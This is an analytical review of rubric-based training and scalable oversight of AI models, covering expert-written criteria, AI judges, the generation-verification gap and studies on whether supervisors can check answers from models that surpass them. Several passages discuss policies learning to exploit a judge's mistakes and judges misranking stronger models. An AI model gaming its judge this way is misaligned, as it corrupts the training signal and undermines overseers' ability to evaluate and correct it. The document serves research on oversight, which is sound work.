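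Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, looks to the history of science, in which people have repeatedly learned things that nobody knew before. He thinks outcome signals are a very important part of the explanation, because some ideas solve real problems or predict experiments correctly and others do not. He is sceptical of training against a judge, which he compares to peer review, because researchers under pressure to please reviewers have filled whole disciplines with findings that do not replicate. His doubt applies to rubric training, which is a form of training against a judge.

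However, Hubinger thinks progress can also come from sources other than outcomes. Philosophy advances without experiments, and outcome signals give people a reason to discover things but not to share them. He has more hope for letting a model think about a problem for a long time and then training it on the result, and for rewarding ideas that improve forecasts. If he is right, something other than outcomes may also take a model past human knowledge, and the sceptic can claim only that a list of criteria written beforehand is unlikely to do so.

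### What the replies ask of the author

Defenders of rubrics have three ways to rescue answers C and D. An author can write open criteria, a judge can compare answers with one another, and developers can revise the rubric during training.

The physician could add an open criterion such as "recommends the safest painkiller for this patient". Suppose the judge applies the newer research and awards the points to D, not B. If the original weights stay the same, D will have 11 points plus the weight of the new criterion and B will still have 14, so D wins only if the new criterion is worth more than 3 points. The physician therefore doesn't need to know the better treatment, but she must give the judge's assessment more weight than her own specific advice. If the judge applies the same outdated belief she holds, it will award the points to B, and D will fall further behind.

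*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the usual advice for writing rubrics, which is to put the correct answer into every factual criterion. If the rubric author's answer is wrong, the judge has no way to correct it.

A physician who instead compares B and C side by side has to notice the claim about paracetamol, confirm it and prefer C because of it. To prefer D, she has to accept that it is better because it contradicts her. Because she must read every pair, her time again limits how many answers can be compared, so developers mostly use models for the comparison. This can work well. Chen and colleagues describe a method, by Jia and others, that bases its criteria on the differences between two answers. Tests that removed parts of the method indicated that the gains came from the comparison, not from the content of the criteria.

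Rezaei and colleagues revised rubrics during training by comparing answers. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge during training. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turned the differences into about eight new criteria, which were added to those that people had written. In one set of runs, the model trained on 1,864 prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, each with about 18 criteria written by experts.

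| How the policy trained | Score on experts' criteria | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.6 | 34.7% |
| Judge's rating, no criteria | 36.7 | 34.5% |
| Criteria from o3-mini | 37.1 | 36.6% |
| Criteria from experts | 39.2 | 36.2% |
| Criteria from experts, plus additions during training | 41.5 | 38.1% |

The score in the first column rose from 39.2 to 41.5 with the additions. But that test contained only criteria written by people, so an insight that the experts lacked could not have raised the score. The rise means that the extra criteria made the policy better at satisfying the experts. Many of the additions concerned general habits, such as backing up claims, organising the answer and giving practical advice. The policy gained 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond, which does not depend on the experts' criteria, but that is about four questions out of 198. The additions also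 came from o3-mini, a stronger model than the policy.

An example in the same paper shows why the reviser's knowledge matters. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. Rezaei and colleagues note that an answer gets no credit for adding "This reaction is specific to CO2", which they present as a desirable quality that revision could pick up. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion rewarding the statement would have taught the policy a mistake. Comparing the two answers could not have revealed the mistake, because the comparison shows only that one of them contains an extra claim.

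Other work on revising rubrics has similar limits. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves a rubric by comparing answers that a model generates, and reports that this produces better policies. It also warns that the model comparing the answers may misjudge those whose quality it cannot verify, such as complex code. Complex code was also the standard example of work that human supervisors would be unable to judge, so the method is weakest on the kind of task for which scalable oversight is most needed.

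*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) derives its criteria from people's exchanges with an AI agent as they work on a task together. On writing tasks, rubrics that a model wrote alone gave the agent's first solutions an average of 98.3%, yet people then revised those solutions over many rounds, so the model had evidently missed most of what they wanted to change. Rubrics revised through these exchanges caught 17.9% more failures in data visualisation than rubrics people had written by themselves, but only about as many in writing. The paper suggests this is because senior doctoral students had written the rubrics for the writing tasks, while general workers had written those for data visualisation. If so, revision compensated for the general workers' lack of expertise but added little to what well-qualified people had already written.

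### How much of an expert's judgment gets into a rubric

Sceptics usually concede that rubrics are at least an efficient way to pass on what experts know while experts are still ahead of the models. Ye and Benton tested this more directly than anyone else, using a model much stronger than either the policy or the judge as a stand-in for the expert.

In their second task, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' quality by 39 points out of 100, which sets the ceiling for that task, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments.

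The expert model wrote each rubric after reading ten of the policy's pieces, along with its own assessments of them and the weak judge's. The rubric focused on where the two sets of assessments differed. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's. They trained the policy for a while, used the expert to check whether it was still improving, and had new rubrics written when it was not. The results below are shares of the gap recovered.

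| What guided the weak judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's ordinary grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric for the whole task | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| A separate rubric for each prompt | very little | no improvement |
| Graded examples for each prompt | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's full feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

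For the stories, the rubrics recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the plain judge and used a fiftieth of the expert samples that direct training needed. But about two-thirds of the possible improvement was still missing. Ye and Benton updated the rubrics several times, and performance hardly rose after the first update. Fine-tuning needed about two and a half times as many expert samples as the rubrics to recover 80% of the gap.

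The rubrics brought no such benefit for the research plans, and Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may gain less from explicit marking guidance. Two models are not enough to establish a trend. But if Ye and Benton are right, written rubrics will help less as judges improve, even while the experts are still much better than the judges.

The fine-tuning results suggest what the rubrics lost. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores soon became useless, and the policy began to get worse within 200 training steps. A judge trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both. The expert had therefore put its knowledge into words in its comments on particular stories, but much of that knowledge disappeared when the expert had to condense them into general instructions. A judge instructed to penalise clichés still has to recognise them, and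 it seems to learn this better from many examples of an expert doing so than from the instruction.

So below expert level, rubrics can use experts efficiently, but they don't always. This conclusion is tentative. The prompt-specific rubrics, which are closest to per-item expert rubrics, got the least favourable test, because the expert model based each one on only two to six assessed samples and the researchers did not generate several versions and keep the best. Each method had only one or two training runs. Stories and research plans also depend heavily on taste, which is hard to express in closed criteria, whereas very little of a physician's knowledge is lost in a criterion such as "warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding".

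The experiment by Goel and colleagues supports that last point, because separate criteria for each research goal did improve their policy's plans. Those criteria named specific things a plan should contain, whereas the criteria in Ye and Benton's experiment came from an expert's reactions to a handful of attempts. Rubrics seem to convey facts and requirements well but general judgment poorly.

### Training on criteria that experts wrote

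Two recent studies used human experts instead of stand-ins, and both report gains. In both, the model being trained was well below the experts' level, so the results are evidence about rubrics passing on what experts already know.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to rewrite questions so that a search system can find the answers. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into one rubric with four criteria, such as whether the new version keeps the names and dates in the original, and used it for every prompt. They prepared the paper for a conference on AI in finance, but the training and test questions came from Natural Questions, a general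 collection.

After training with the rubric, the system found a passage containing the answer among its top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% both after training without the rubric and when searching for the original question. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers higher, by about one point in a hundred. The improvement is small, and anyone who reads carefully could apply the criteria.

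Part of the training reward came from a program that checked whether the search had found the answer and how high it appeared in the results. Training on this outcome signal alone produced a policy no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the experts' criteria, at 15% to 45% of the reward, produced the whole gain. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the outcome signal gave training enough variation to learn from and that the criteria gave it a useful direction. This suggests that, at least for a weak model, expert criteria and measured outcomes work better together than outcomes do alone. Bansal and colleagues also warn that any blind spot in the judgment of a few experts can spread through the trained model and affect which documents users see.

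*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports larger gains. The paper is from Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data and so has an interest in the result. Specialists wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and similar office work. Qwen3-4B was trained on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On prompts it had not seen, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model from the same family about 60 times its size met 73.9% without this training. The gain comes from a single training run.

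The model learned more than the content of the criteria. It improved on two independent tests of instruction following, from 28.2% to 36.6% on one and from 41.1% to 51.2% on the other. The biggest gain, 22 points, was in remembering instructions over a long conversation, even though all the training prompts were single requests. A second experiment trained the much larger GLM 4.6 on simulated customer-support work. The share of new tasks it completed rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it got better at unrelated jobs such as managing computer systems.

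This transfer counts against the crudest form of the sceptical view, in which a model only memorises what the rubrics contain. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* offers the plausible explanation that keeping track of 19 requirements in one prompt is the same skill as keeping track of them over many turns. But the specialists already had that skill. They wrote a reference answer for every prompt before writing the criteria, so they could do the tasks themselves, and the policy learned to do them more reliably.

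Surge AI's specialists also need to be ahead of the models to prepare their rubrics. While writing, they grade leading models' answers and adjust each prompt until those models fail often enough for training to have something to correct. To test the judge, they edit an answer so that the correct verdict on a criterion changes, then check that the judge's verdict changes too. Both steps require the specialist to know for certain whether the answer is right. As models improve, specialists will find fewer mistakes to build prompts around, and they will be unable to tell whether the models have stopped making mistakes or have started making ones that specialists cannot see.

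## The case that the difference is one of degree

How soon specialists become unable to find a model's mistakes depends partly on how long they have to look. A physician who spends two hours on a rubric may miss an error that she would find in two weeks. The hopeful and the sceptical arguments mostly treat a specialist's ability as fixed, but it may rise with the time and money she is given. If it does, the shortages of time and judgment are less separate than they seem.

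### Supervision at a price

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes the general form of this argument in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). The case he considers most central is a model that takes a great many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand, but only after spending far more time than they have. He accepts that the case people usually picture also matters, in which a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no human can understand. In the more central case, better oversight methods let people supervise better in the same amount of time.

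The budget for each action matters in practice, because a developer who has to check many actions will never spend close to the whole project's budget on one of them. Shlegeris grants that some actions would be too subtle to catch even with the whole budget, and for these it makes no difference whether checking is too expensive or impossible. But he thinks much of the danger comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape the check it actually gets, but implausible that it would escape one that used the whole budget.

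One reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since one left turn in a maze makes little sense apart from the whole route. Another participant gave the example of a coding agent that submits a change to a program. A reviewer can read the change, the tests and the record of the agent's work, then rate the result and look for security holes. Further questions narrowed the claim to judging how good the submitted solution is, which does not require knowing the best one. In another reply, a participant agreed that the difference is one of degree but pointed to research on debate in which other kinds of difficulty return.

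The narrower claim fits rubrics less well than it fits code review. A rubric's author, unlike a code reviewer, normally works without seeing the answer to be judged, so she comes closer to needing to know the best solution herself. More time helps her most if she spends some of it reading what models write.

### What 60,000 hours could buy

Consider an invented training run with 5,000 prompts, 16 answers to each and three passes through the whole set. Experts could grade every answer themselves, at 15 minutes each, or spend two hours on a rubric for each prompt:

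> grading every answer = 5,000 × 16 × 3 × 0.25 hours = 60,000 hours
>
> writing rubrics = 5,000 × 2 hours = 10,000 hours

Each further pass would add 20,000 hours of grading but no rubric writing. With three passes, rubrics save 50,000 hours, or ten for each prompt. A developer willing to pay for the grading could spend those hours on the rubrics instead.

| Use of 60,000 expert hours | Prompts | Hours per prompt |
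|---|---|---|
| Grade all 48 answers to each prompt | 5,000 | 12 |
| One author studies each case at length | 5,000 | 12 |
| Three authors work for two hours each, then spend six hours between them settling differences | 5,000 | 12 |
| One author writes for two hours, then two reviewers search for wrong criteria for five hours each | 5,000 | 12 |
| A team studies far fewer cases in depth | 600 | 100 |

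Two hours is probably too little time to write a rubric for a difficult prompt. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a benchmark of 101 prompts for AI research assistants took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt. At that rate, 5,000 rubrics would take 140,000 hours, more than twice as long as the grading. However, the 2,800 hours cover all the work on the benchmark, not only the rubrics, and nobody could mark a long research report properly in 15 minutes. In *Exposía* (2026), a collection of students' research proposals and peer reviews, grading one proposal against criteria took one to two hours. At an hour per answer, grading in the invented run would take 240,000 hours, 100,000 more than writing the rubrics even at 28 hours each.

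With more time to study, the physician could correct the criterion that took points from answer D for telling the patient, who takes warfarin, to avoid paracetamol. If the newer research is hard to find, and each hour of reading gives her an independent 5% chance of finding it, her chance is about 10% after two hours, 46% after twelve and over 99% after a hundred. Once she finds it, she can rewrite the criterion so that D earns the points.

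Some of the extra time would make a rubric more accurate without adding to its author's knowledge. The specialists in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* read several models' answers before they write a rubric, and they restate what the user wants. For example, if someone who is fluently summarising a Spanish economics article asks for help improving their Spanish, a rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The specialists also have to write criteria that are clear to the judge. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and it failed because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration.

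Additional authors would find some mistakes but perhaps not many. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics in finance and law, an independent expert agreed with 93.9% of the finished criteria. If rubrics of 20 criteria had the same rate of disagreement, the invented run would contain about 6,100 disputed criteria, and the saved hours would allow about eight hours on each. That is enough to settle many disputes, but experts who share a mistaken belief would not dispute the criteria based on it.

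Experts from different fields can check one another, and together they can also evaluate answers that none of them could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does this with labels that only rule an answer out. For instance, a patient might have one of four diseases, each from a different specialty. No specialist can name the right one, but one of them can rule out a disease from her own field. If she rules out one of the three wrong diseases at random, a model's wrong diagnosis will match it a third of the time. So if specialists rule out 10% of the model's diagnoses, about 30% of its diagnoses are wrong. The specialists can therefore estimate the model's accuracy without knowing the right diagnosis for any patient. The method also provided a useful training signal, but it relies on a short list of possible answers, which free-form advice doesn't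 have.

Reviewers searching for wrong criteria could start with the nine kinds of fault that Aich and colleagues list, which include missing criteria, excessive rigidity and weights that do not match importance. Specialists still need to confirm the paper's finding about misplaced weights, because GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel. AI inspection also raises many false alarms. When Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any, in a rubric, it labelled only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. Most of the nine faults also concern how a rubric is built rather than whether its facts are right. To find factual mistakes, reviewers could look for criteria that strong models keep failing and check each time whether the model or the criterion is wrong. This search would turn up the paracetamol criterion, because answers like D fail it.

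Spending 100 hours on each of 600 prompts makes sense only if a model can learn enough from so few prompts. Shlegeris thinks this may happen as models grow, and that supervisors may then do best with far fewer and far more expensive judgments than they use today. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this trade-off on yes-or-no classification tasks, where correct labels cost ten times as much as labels from a small, unreliable model. When the budget could buy at most 64 correct labels, training on the cheap labels alone worked best. A mixture worked best when the budget could buy 256 to 512 correct labels, and correct labels alone worked best when it could buy about 1,024 or more.

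Larger models also needed fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, about a thousand correct labels did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. The result supports Shlegeris's guess about quantity, but their expensive labels were the right answers, so somebody had to know them.

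How experts use their time may matter as much as how much of it they have. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce the work at three levels of quality. In some assessments the lawyers scored a document against an existing expert rubric, and in others they compared two documents directly.

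| Method | Correlation with the intended order | Share of judgments that favoured the better document |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against a rubric | 0.150 | 54.2% |
| Comparing two documents | 0.908 | 66.9% |

The comparisons also took less than half as long. With only three levels per task, the correlation can vary widely, and the difference is smaller on the second measure. Still, these lawyers saw differences in quality that the rubrics largely didn't capture. Experts might therefore make better use of some of the saved hours by comparing answers first and then writing criteria for the differences they noticed.

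Experts will also need time to check whether training is still working. Ye and Benton, who adopt Shlegeris's framing, spent most of their expert samples on choosing between rubrics and watching for the point where the policy got worse. For the stories, choosing the best rubrics took 800 samples, and each later check took 100. In the invented run, checking 100 answers at five hours each would take 500 hours, so even thorough checks are feasible. Delay may be a bigger problem. Shlegeris notes that training suffers when judgments arrive late, and a team that needs days to revise a rubric must either pause training or continue on the old criteria.

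### When more time does not help

One objection is that more time does not help if no available expert would recognise the better answer. If nobody has run the trial that would favour D's painkiller, the physician could not find its result even in a hundred hours of reading.

GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional who, according to The Decoder, had unlimited time. This offers some support for the objection, but the physicians were writing answers, not judging them or writing criteria. They may also have used little of the time they were allowed, and what a physician does in half an hour is weak evidence of what she could do in twelve hours.

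Shlegeris could reply that what experts can recognise is not fixed. A physician with more time can work through the evidence for a surprising claim, and better tools, including AI, can help her search more of it. A pharmacologist may recognise what she does not. Even the missing trial is partly a funding problem, and once someone has run it, any competent physician can write the criterion.

This reply works where the evidence exists or someone can produce it with reasonable effort. The trial example partly supports the sceptic, because the new knowledge comes from measured outcomes, as Silver and Sutton recommend, and the rubric only passes it on. The reply also doesn't establish how fast the required effort grows, and a difference of degree could still make supervision impractical. If each generation of models doubled the hours needed to catch a typical mistake, going from two hours per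 rubric to twelve would keep up for fewer than three generations, and going to a hundred would keep up for fewer than six.

Even for models only slightly ahead of their supervisors, Shlegeris's view holds only if most of the models' mistakes are the kind that careful people eventually find.

### Signs that expert time has stopped helping

If extra hours no longer improved rubrics, several things should happen together. People who know more than the rubric writers would judge a policy trained on 100-hour rubrics to be no better than one trained on twelve-hour rubrics. Reviewers would stop finding real mistakes, or further study would no longer settle their disagreements. If researchers planted errors in the criteria, reviewers with more time would catch no more of them. And where the right answer later became known, criteria that took longer to write would be no closer to it.

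Even when every answer meets a criterion, better criteria may still be available. *RARE* (2026) describes training on video scripts in which more and more of the original criteria gave full credit to all eight answers in a group, and so stopped distinguishing between them. The researchers then continued training from the same point with either the old rubric or a revised one. After 20 more steps, the revised rubric had produced better scripts in all three cases tested.

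A policy that stops improving can be misleading in the same way. Ye and Benton's policies hardly improved after the first rubric update, but the stand-in expert was still far ahead of them, so a lack of expertise cannot explain this. Ye and Benton attribute it to the judge becoming harder to correct through instructions once the policy had trained against it.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a curve. It measures how often a judge picks the answer that people preferred. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two human-written criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Adding more model-generated rubrics did not help, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slipped from 48.0% with four to 46.8% with 32.

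Accuracy levelled off at around 85% for the best judges. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to real ambiguity and to judges that misapply sound criteria. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. More expert time would not fix that kind of error. The number of criteria is also a rough substitute for hours of work. The test used human preference as the standard, so it could not detect a rubric that surpassed human judgment.

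None of these experiments varied the hours experts spent on each rubric while keeping everything else the same. A sandwiched version could do so without training a model. Separate groups of medical students would write rubrics for the same 100 prompts, spending two, 12 or 100 hours on each rubric, and a judge would use the rubrics to rank answers that specialists had already ranked. If the students' rubrics came close to the specialists' ranking as the hours increased, Shlegeris would be right about that range of ability. If they levelled off well short of it, while rubrics by specialists did better with the same judge, the students would have reached a limit that more time does not raise. The students' work would take 11,400 hours, less than a quarter of the hours that rubrics save in the invented training run.

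## Whether checking an answer stays easier than writing one

Students could succeed in that test only if they could recognise good medical advice they would not have thought of themselves. The hopeful case for rubrics similarly depends on checking an answer taking less skill than writing one. This is plainly true of some tasks. Whether it stays true once a model surpasses its supervisors depends on what the judge has to check, which a rubric's author decides when wording each criterion.

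### What the judge has to know

A closed criterion, such as the one about ibuprofen and bleeding, is easy for the judge to apply because the physician has already supplied the medical fact. But an answer earns no credit under that criterion for anything the physician did not know when she wrote it.

An open criterion has no such limit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses one that requires medical answers to be factually correct about "dosages, mechanisms, contraindications, and expected outcomes", so the verdict can be no more reliable than the judge's knowledge of pharmacology. The criterion also requires answers not to contradict clinical consensus, so Answer D, which followed newer research in advising the patient taking warfarin to avoid paracetamol, could fail even if the judge knew the research.

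Now suppose that neither the physician nor the judge knows that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. No closed criterion will mention it. Under an open criterion, the judge has to decide whether answer C's claim about it is true, and training benefits only if the judge passes true claims of this kind more often than false ones:

> average reward for being right = weight × (share of true claims passed − share of false claims passed)

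If a rubric criterion is worth 5 points, a judge that passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones gives correct answers an average of 3 points more than incorrect ones. A judge that passes 60% of both gives correct answers no advantage, however many points the criterion is worth. If the judge's grading reflects a common misconception, it may pass more false claims than true ones, and training then pushes the model towards the mistake.

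A closed criterion can therefore train a policy beyond what its judge knows, and an open one can train it beyond what the criterion's author knows. For the policy to surpass both, the judge must be able to recognise that something is true without having known it before, perhaps by following a calculation in the answer.

Some developers combine the two kinds of criterion. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, AI judges compare each essay with a reference solution but credit departures from it "only if they are legally sound". A medical version of this rule could reward answer D only if the judge could tell that D was right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes two problems with judging short factual answers. Judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and judges that rely on references alone mark down correct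 answers that the references omit.

### Measuring the gap

Motwani and colleagues give the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the quality of a single answer with the quality of the answer that the model itself picks from several attempts:

> G = average of Q(x, y) when the model writes one answer
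>
> V(N) = average of Q(x, y\*), where y\* is the answer the model ranks highest among N of its own
>
> generation-verification gap = V(N) − G

A model has a gap if this difference is positive for some N. Suppose half of a model's answers have a quality of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, so G is 0.6. If the model writes two answers and always picks the better one, V(2) is 0.7 and the gap is 0.1. If it picks at random, there is no gap.

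For two answers, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is the product of two quantities:

> gap = (average difference in quality between two answers) × (judge's skill at telling them apart)

Skill is the probability of choosing the better answer, minus one half, with pairs that differ more in quality counting for more. In the example, half of all pairs of answers differ in quality by 0.4 and the rest are equal, so the average difference is 0.2. A judge that picks the better answer of an unequal pair 75% of the time has a skill of 0.25, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. A judge that picks it only 40% of the time has a skill of −0.1, and its choices lower the average quality by 0.02.

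The gap can therefore vanish because the answers have become equally good, or because the judge can no longer tell which is better. It can also turn negative if the policy learns to write answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. Motwani and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of training, that a small enough update improves the policy in proportion to the gap at that moment, so a gap at the start of training does not guarantee later improvement.

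One experiment tested whether the gap between checking and writing grows with the number of answers and the size of the model. It used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several short stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with others the model had written. The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model had only two to choose from. The win rate rose with every increase in the number of stories and was always higher for the larger model.

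The rise with the number of stories is unsurprising, since even a slightly skilled judge usually does better with more stories to choose from, at least at first. The effect of model size matters more for oversight, but the evidence for it comes from two small models and one type of writing, with a much stronger model as referee.

### Learning from one's own judgment

Motwani and colleagues then used the gap to train the smaller model. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair, 28 in all, on a single criterion. Each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The researchers added another criterion after every 100 training steps until there were 13. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the older ones split the other half equally. When the fifth criterion was added, for example, it had a weight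 of 1/2 and the first four had 1/8 each.

The staggered schedule keeps the model from optimizing for one criterion for too long. Models trained on a single criterion for 200 steps kept getting better at meeting it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell.

The method doesn't need people to mark the policy's answers or a stronger model to judge them, but it still depends on people to define a good answer. The researchers specified the 13 story criteria by hand, and nearly all are open-ended, such as whether the story presents fresh ideas. For medical conversations, they drew up 13 general criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which doctors wrote, and from another team's medical criteria.

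Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The table below compares this training method with others used on the same model. FictionBench tests story writing by having GPT-5.2 compare the trained model's stories with the original model's. The consensus version of HealthBench uses only criteria that several doctors have approved.

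| How Qwen3-4B trained | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain | HealthBench consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric rewards | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Doctors' criteria for each prompt | not tested | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| All criteria at once, comparing pairs | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria added one at a time, scoring each answer alone | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria added one at a time, comparing pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

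Most of the improvement in stories comes from comparing pairs, while most of the improvement in medicine comes from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues explain this difference by the type of criterion. A judge can fairly easily check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing a second answer, but scoring a plot is harder without another to compare it with.

The second row of the table compares per-item expert rubrics with general criteria. Thirteen general criteria, applied by a judge no more capable than the policy, improved the model slightly more than the criteria doctors wrote separately for each conversation. The difference on the full test is about one percentage point, which is too small to support a conclusion. The larger difference on the consensus version may arise because that version's criteria are also general. Still, if a small model gains about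 as much from a few general standards as from thousands of specific ones, much of what it learns is probably good general habits rather than medicine.

The experiment supports the hopeful view in one respect. By the end of training, the policy wrote better stories than its judge could write, and the judge's comparisons had helped it improve. The method also worked better for larger models. With 0.6 billion parameters, the trained model's stories beat the untrained model's 54.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a model with 14 billion.

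However, even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the trained 4-billion-parameter model was still worse than bigger models without this training. It won 40.0% of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B, up from 12.1%, and 27.9% with Qwen3-14B, up from 1.8%. The annotators and GPT-5.2 could easily judge its work, and an earlier version of the model could judge it well enough to be useful. Stories by a weak writer differ in obvious ways, such as whether the plot makes sense. An expert-level model already avoids most obvious faults, and its judge may be unable to detect the differences that remain. Improvement from a low starting point therefore doesn't show how much easier judging is than writing at expert level.

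### Recognising facts and following arguments

A story and a medical claim may both be easier for a judge to assess than to write, but for quite different reasons. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. A model can recognise a fact that it fails to recall (a factual gap), check a solution that would be hard to find (a computational gap), or prefer a better piece of writing without being able to produce one (an aesthetic gap). Stories mostly involve the aesthetic gap, while much medical advice depends on facts.

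To study the gap between recognising a fact and recalling it, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including cures for imaginary diseases, and trained eight small open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise the facts first, but with more training they usually learned to recall them too. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise nor recall the least documented figures, could recognise others but not recall them, and could do both for the best documented.

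So for factual questions, checking is easier than writing only when a model has partly learned the fact. A physician who has forgotten a drug interaction might still recognise it in an answer, and so might a judge. Recognition can't help either of them confirm an interaction that nobody has yet recorded.

Judges may have trouble even with discoveries they have read about. Davidson and colleagues changed the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to check them. The new training sentences included no statement that the old answers were wrong.

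A medical judge that behaved like this might accept both paracetamol and answer D's painkiller when asked whether an answer "recommends the safest painkiller for this patient", even after reading the newer research. B and D would then gain the same number of points, and B would keep its lead of 3 however much weight the criterion carried. Comparing the two answers directly might avoid this, because the judge could not approve both.

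The computational gap offers more hope of supervising answers that go beyond what the judge knows. A program that checks formal proofs works just as well on a proof that no mathematician could have found. Judges can likewise follow a dosage calculation or an argument from trial data that they would not have produced themselves. But an argument about warfarin eventually depends on facts about patients, which a judge cannot establish by checking the steps. Debate and other methods are meant to give a weak judge more steps it can check.

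If checking an answer is no easier than writing one, judging a better model can be worse than useless. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can reverse the order of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets those 80 and 10 more right, and another gets the same 80 and 15 more. If the judge grades against its own answers, it marks 90 of the first model's answers correct but only 85 of the second's, so it ranks the worse model higher.

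| | Correct answers | Answers matching the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 90 | 90 |
| Second model | 95 | 85 |

The second model is better but scores lower, because each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes it loses a point.

Experts can correct for an AI judge's mistakes by checking some of the answers themselves. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it can at best halve the number of expert-checked answers needed to measure the model's performance. In their experiments, the number fell by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

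This result concerns measurement rather than training, but it sets a demanding standard for both. A judge avoids the limit only if it judges more accurately than the model answers. That is a modest requirement when the model is right 60% of the time, but checking has to keep improving as answers improve, and a judge of a model that is right 98% of the time must be right even more often.

Judges trained on older models' answers tend to be less accurate when assessing newer models' answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The training solutions came from models that solved about 17% to 26% of the problems. The judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on solutions from newer models that solved 42% to 50%, depending on the judge and how it was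 trained. Retraining on the newer models' solutions improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points, but the researchers relied on an answer key to do this.

### Knowing what to look for

Checking an answer also involves deciding what to check. *RubricBench* separates this decision from the checking and measures how often judges pick the answer that people preferred. Zhang and colleagues had judges compare 1,147 pairs of answers using no criteria, criteria that each judge wrote itself, and criteria that people wrote. Two annotators drafted each human rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their drafts.

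| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

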